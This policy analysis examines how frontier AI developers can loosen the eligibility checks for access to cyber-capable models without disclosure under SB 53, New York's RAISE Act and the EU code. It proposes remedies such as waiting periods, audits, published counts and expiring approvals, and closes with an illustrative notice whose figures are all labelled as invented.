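CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers of the most advanced models should have to publish safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the explanation can come after the change. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define a material modification, so the developer is the first to judge what counts as one.

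Companies usually put eligibility criteria on a help page, and SB 53 covers them only indirectly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework names a trusted access programme as one possible safeguard. A company whose framework mentions only "trusted access" can stop confirming each applicant's employer without amending the framework. If the framework promised that check, dropping it would break the framework until the company amended it.

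The law also requires a public report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must include any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on the model's use. A company could argue that a condition for one access tier isn't generally applicable. Even if the condition does qualify, changing it between model releases doesn't trigger a new report.

SB 53's ban on false statements may reach further because it isn't confined to the framework. It bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a help page still promised employer checks after the company had stopped making them, the company could be breaking the law. But it could avoid this by deleting the promise without telling anyone.

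The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law further for hacking. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so it largely leaves out criminals who direct the model step by step, the people eligibility checks mainly exist to stop. The definition also covers expert-level help with biological weapons, so the law fits access rules for biology better.

The definition excludes risk from information that people can already find in similar form, but only if they can find it outside AI models. This guards against the circular availability argument, because a developer can't claim the exclusion just because a rival's model gives the same answer.

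New York's RAISE Act has almost the same disclosure duties as California's law. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires more detail in the framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also includes a rulemaking section, so the state's regulator might be able to add duties that cover eligibility criteria. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

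The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and following it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. One example of a safeguard in its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, is to limit access to vetted users at first and then expand it gradually. Signatories describe their safeguards in a report on each model. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that a change, such as a material change in how people use the model, has materially undermined the case for its safety.

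| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a change to the framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Send the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a log of how and why it changed |
| When a new model comes out | Publish its intended uses and general restrictions | Publish its intended uses and general restrictions | Send the AI Office a report that includes the safeguards |
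| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
| Does it cover an edit to an eligibility page? | Only if the edit breaks or changes the framework, or makes a statement misleading | Only if the edit breaks or changes the framework, or makes a statement misleading | Possibly, if the edit seriously weakens the case for the model's safety |

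The EU code therefore comes closest to covering eligibility criteria, but customers and researchers may never see the disclosures. Companies disclose to regulators under the EU's rules and to the public under California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Under the code, companies publish summaries only where necessary to deal with the risks.

Companies can also choose which promises become binding. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. The framework set out levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. A company could likewise publish strict access rules on its help page and include only a vague version in the legally enforceable document.

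Publishing criteria can help impostors, as developers may object, when a criterion rests on the applicant's word, because impostors can read what to claim. It helps them much less when applicants need proof. An impostor who reads that a small testing firm needs two certified testers and a year-old business registration would still need both. Companies can publish the standards and the number of people who meet them, while keeping private how they spot forged documents or suspicious accounts. SB 53 already allows something similar for the documents it requires. A developer may remove details to protect security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years.

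### Waiting periods and approvers outside the sales team

A notice is more useful if people can respond before the change happens. The old notice-and-wait rule on computer exports showed that the wait has to be long enough for auditors to finish their work. For AI access, 60 days might be a reasonable compromise. That is already more than a quarter of the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview's hacking ability, so a longer wait could use up much of the time defenders have before attackers get similar tools.

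A rigid threshold could do more harm than a delay. It might keep a hospital's security team from using a tool that could find the flaw attackers are already exploiting. It can also distort a company's judgement of its own models. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, as saying the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

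A good rule would therefore let companies loosen their criteria but require them to give reasons. The waiting period would apply only to loosening, so a company could tighten a criterion immediately. In an emergency, it could also admit defenders at once, as long as it published the exception within a few days and the exception lapsed after a month.

Requiring a company to give reasons for loosening a threshold doesn't stop it if it is willing to accept criticism. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes an assessment in which reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Anthropic had published and explained its change, and went ahead with it.

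Small changes can also add up, even if each has a good reason, as Chris Painter of METR warned when Anthropic made its policy more flexible. A notice should compare the new criterion with both the previous one and the programme's original, so that readers can see the total change.

The person who approves a looser rule or an individual exception should not gain from the sale. A company could give this job to a safety manager who gets no sales bonus and sees every exception. This would probably work better for routine requests than for changes the chief executive wants, because the safety manager and the head of sales usually answer to the same boss. For its highest access tier, Anthropic involves an outsider by reviewing applications with the US government.

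A government approver needs published criteria too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. An organisation that was refused early access could then compare itself with those criteria.

### Auditors, test applications and published counts

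American policy seems to be moving towards outside audits without settling who chooses and pays the auditors, which is the weakness the Gujarat reform addressed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

Other proposals would make auditors more independent. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, to assess models under the June executive order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that because there are only about five leading developers, the government might do the work faster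 and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. New York lawmakers, by contrast, removed third-party audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

An independent audit does not help if it checks the company against a standard the company has already loosened. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because the framework requires so little. Auditors of an access programme would need every past version of the criteria, the list of exceptions, and a sample of approved applications. They could then judge those applications by the older criteria and count how many would have failed.

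Test applications can show whether reviewers apply the criteria properly, as test orders did for DNA companies. They can also be used on a partner's product, where the partner checks eligibility. But a tester who uses a false identity may break the company's terms or the law, so an auditor or regulator would have to authorise the test without warning the reviewers.

Testing with fake applications is best at detecting checks that have become very weak. If a company misses 1 impostor in 100, there is about a 60 per cent chance that it would reject all 50 fake applications and the test would find nothing. If it misses 30 in 100, at least one of the 50 would almost certainly get through.

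Publishing counts takes less work than either. OpenAI already publishes transparency reports on data requests, content moderation and child safety, so it has experience counting sensitive decisions and reporting the totals. A company could publish quarterly counts of applications, approvals, refusals, exceptions and removals for each access tier, along with the median time a reviewer spends on an application.

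If a company's approval rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent, the cause could be better applicants or less careful reviewers. If the median review time also falls from 30 minutes to 10, carelessness becomes more likely, though better software could save time too. An auditor could settle the question by reviewing a sample of the applications again, so the counts are most useful for deciding where to audit.

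### Approvals and limits that expire

Expiry dates are the best defence against outdated numbers because they make someone re-examine a rule that has been left unchanged. Review alone is not enough, since the income limit for accredited investors has stayed the same despite reviews. A limit on users or usage should lapse unless the company publishes a reason for keeping it.

California has a weaker version of this for SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That figure could become outdated as quickly as the old computer limits did. From January 2027, the state's technology department must assess each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department can only make recommendations, so the figure stays the same unless legislators change it.

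Individual approvals should expire too, especially when a company starts offering a stronger model through the same tier. OpenAI's limits on Daybreak Blue had much the same effect as expiry, but Anthropic carried Glasswing members over without a new application.

Renewal has to recheck eligibility. Re-enrolment in the fentanyl programme refreshed doctors' training but didn't check whether their patients were eligible. At renewal, an access programme should check whether a member still works for the same employer and still needs the capability.

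### Liability and reports from employees

Legal liability can influence decisions that no outsider sees. In the earlier hypothetical example, the seller profited from a 1,000-dollar customer because it bore only 5 per cent of the expected damage. If a court made it bear half, its expected loss would be 2,500 dollars and the customer would no longer be profitable. The seller would then have reason to check customers more carefully, even if nobody reviewed its criteria.

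A victim would have to trace the attack to a particular model and show that the company had approved the customer carelessly. Archived criteria would help by showing what the company had promised to check at the time. The Institute for Security and Technology says liability for severe harms would give other duties consequences, but notes that the blueprint it reviewed states this only as a principle. Turning that principle into a workable standard is the hardest part.

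Regulatory fines are small compared with revenue. Gallagher put Anthropic's annualized revenue at nearly $20 billion. At that rate, the company would earn SB 53's maximum fine for one violation in less than half an hour.

The first public dispute under SB 53 shows that vague eligibility criteria would also be hard to enforce in court. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that ability. California's Attorney General, who alone can sue for a civil penalty under the law,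 would not confirm or deny an investigation.

States can also use older laws. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has sued OpenAI under the state's general law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The case concerns the dangers of ChatGPT, not vetting, but a company that advertised employer checks it no longer made might face a claim under such a law, whatever it had promised in its safety framework.

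Employees are often the first to know that checks have weakened. SB 53 protects those who report to the authorities and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales employee who sees an exception wouldn't qualify, and a contractor who reviews applications might not either.

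The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and loosening a criterion on a help page may do neither. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but it helps only if the change was illegal.

Company policies have similar gaps. AIWI (2025), a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, points out that the reporting policy Anthropic published in December 2025 covered only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A better policy would also protect a reviewer who reports that managers have changed a published check without telling anyone. In New York, the final RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState.

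### What the bills in Congress would add

The FRONTIER Act would set national requirements for risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. By 4 December there were two further proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three has become law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

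| Proposal | What it would add | What it could miss about eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and a power to block models | Changes to customer criteria, unless evaluators also review access rules |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Criteria that loosen after approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against others | Deliberate misuse by a customer the company should have refused |

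The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could be the most useful addition, because people inside a company can see weaker checks and exceptions as they happen. Lawmakers would have to give the evaluators access to customer approvals as well as models. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator might be able to make approval conditional on the developer's proposed eligibility criteria, so that loosening them would require another approval.

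Developers are trying to influence these rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### An invented notice: employer checks become self-attestation

Suppose a company contacts the employer of everyone who applies to use a model that can write exploits, then decides to accept applicants' own statements about their jobs instead. It could make the change on its help page by replacing "we confirm your employer" with "you confirm your employer". None of the disclosure rules in California, New York or the EU clearly requires the company to tell the public. A good rule would require something like the following notice, in which every figure is invented.

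| Item | Notice |
|---|---|
| Published | 1 March 2027 |
| Takes effect | 30 April 2027 |
| Old text | "We contact your employer to confirm that your job includes security testing." |
| New text | "You must declare that your job includes security testing. We contact the employers of a random 5 per cent of applicants." |
| Reason | One applicant in five gives up while waiting for an employer to reply. |
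| Total change since launch | At first we also required a professional reference. We dropped that requirement in October 2026. |
| Expected applications | 3,000 a quarter, up from 2,000 |
| Expected approvals | 2,400 a quarter, up from 1,200 |
| Estimated miss rate | We expect to approve 30 per cent of applicants who lie about their job, up from 4 per cent. We sent 200 test applications through each process. |
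| New safeguard | New members can't use the model on live systems for their first 90 days. |
| Approved by | The head of safety, who receives no sales bonus |
| Review | 31 October 2027. The old text returns that day unless we publish the results and a new notice. |

The expected number of approvals doubles, but the number of impostors admitted rises much faster. If one applicant in ten lies about their job, the old process admits 4 per cent of 200 liars, or 8 people a quarter. The new one admits 30 per cent of 300, or 90 people. The 90-day limit offers some protection, but an impostor can wait it out. The change would count as erosion, even though the company had announced it, unless the company had evidence that the limit or its monitoring made up for the elevenfold increase.

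An outsider could compare the old text with an archived copy and check that the company waited 60 days. Quarterly counts would show whether approvals stayed near 2,400. An authorised tester could send 50 applications that list false jobs and expect about 15 approvals. If the company approved 25, its estimate would probably be wrong, because a correct estimate would lead to 25 or more approvals in only about one in 400 such tests.

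Some of the notice would be hard to verify, because nobody outside the company would know how many real applicants lie or whether applicants gave up because of the wait. The company's test applications might also be easier to spot than a skilled impostor's, in which case the true miss rate would be higher. An auditor could examine the test applications and the records of people who dropped out.

Publishing a 30 per cent miss rate might also encourage impostors to try. The company could publish a range, such as 25 to 35 per cent, and give the exact figure and test methods to the auditor. If it thought even the range was too dangerous to publish, it would have a strong reason to keep the employer check.
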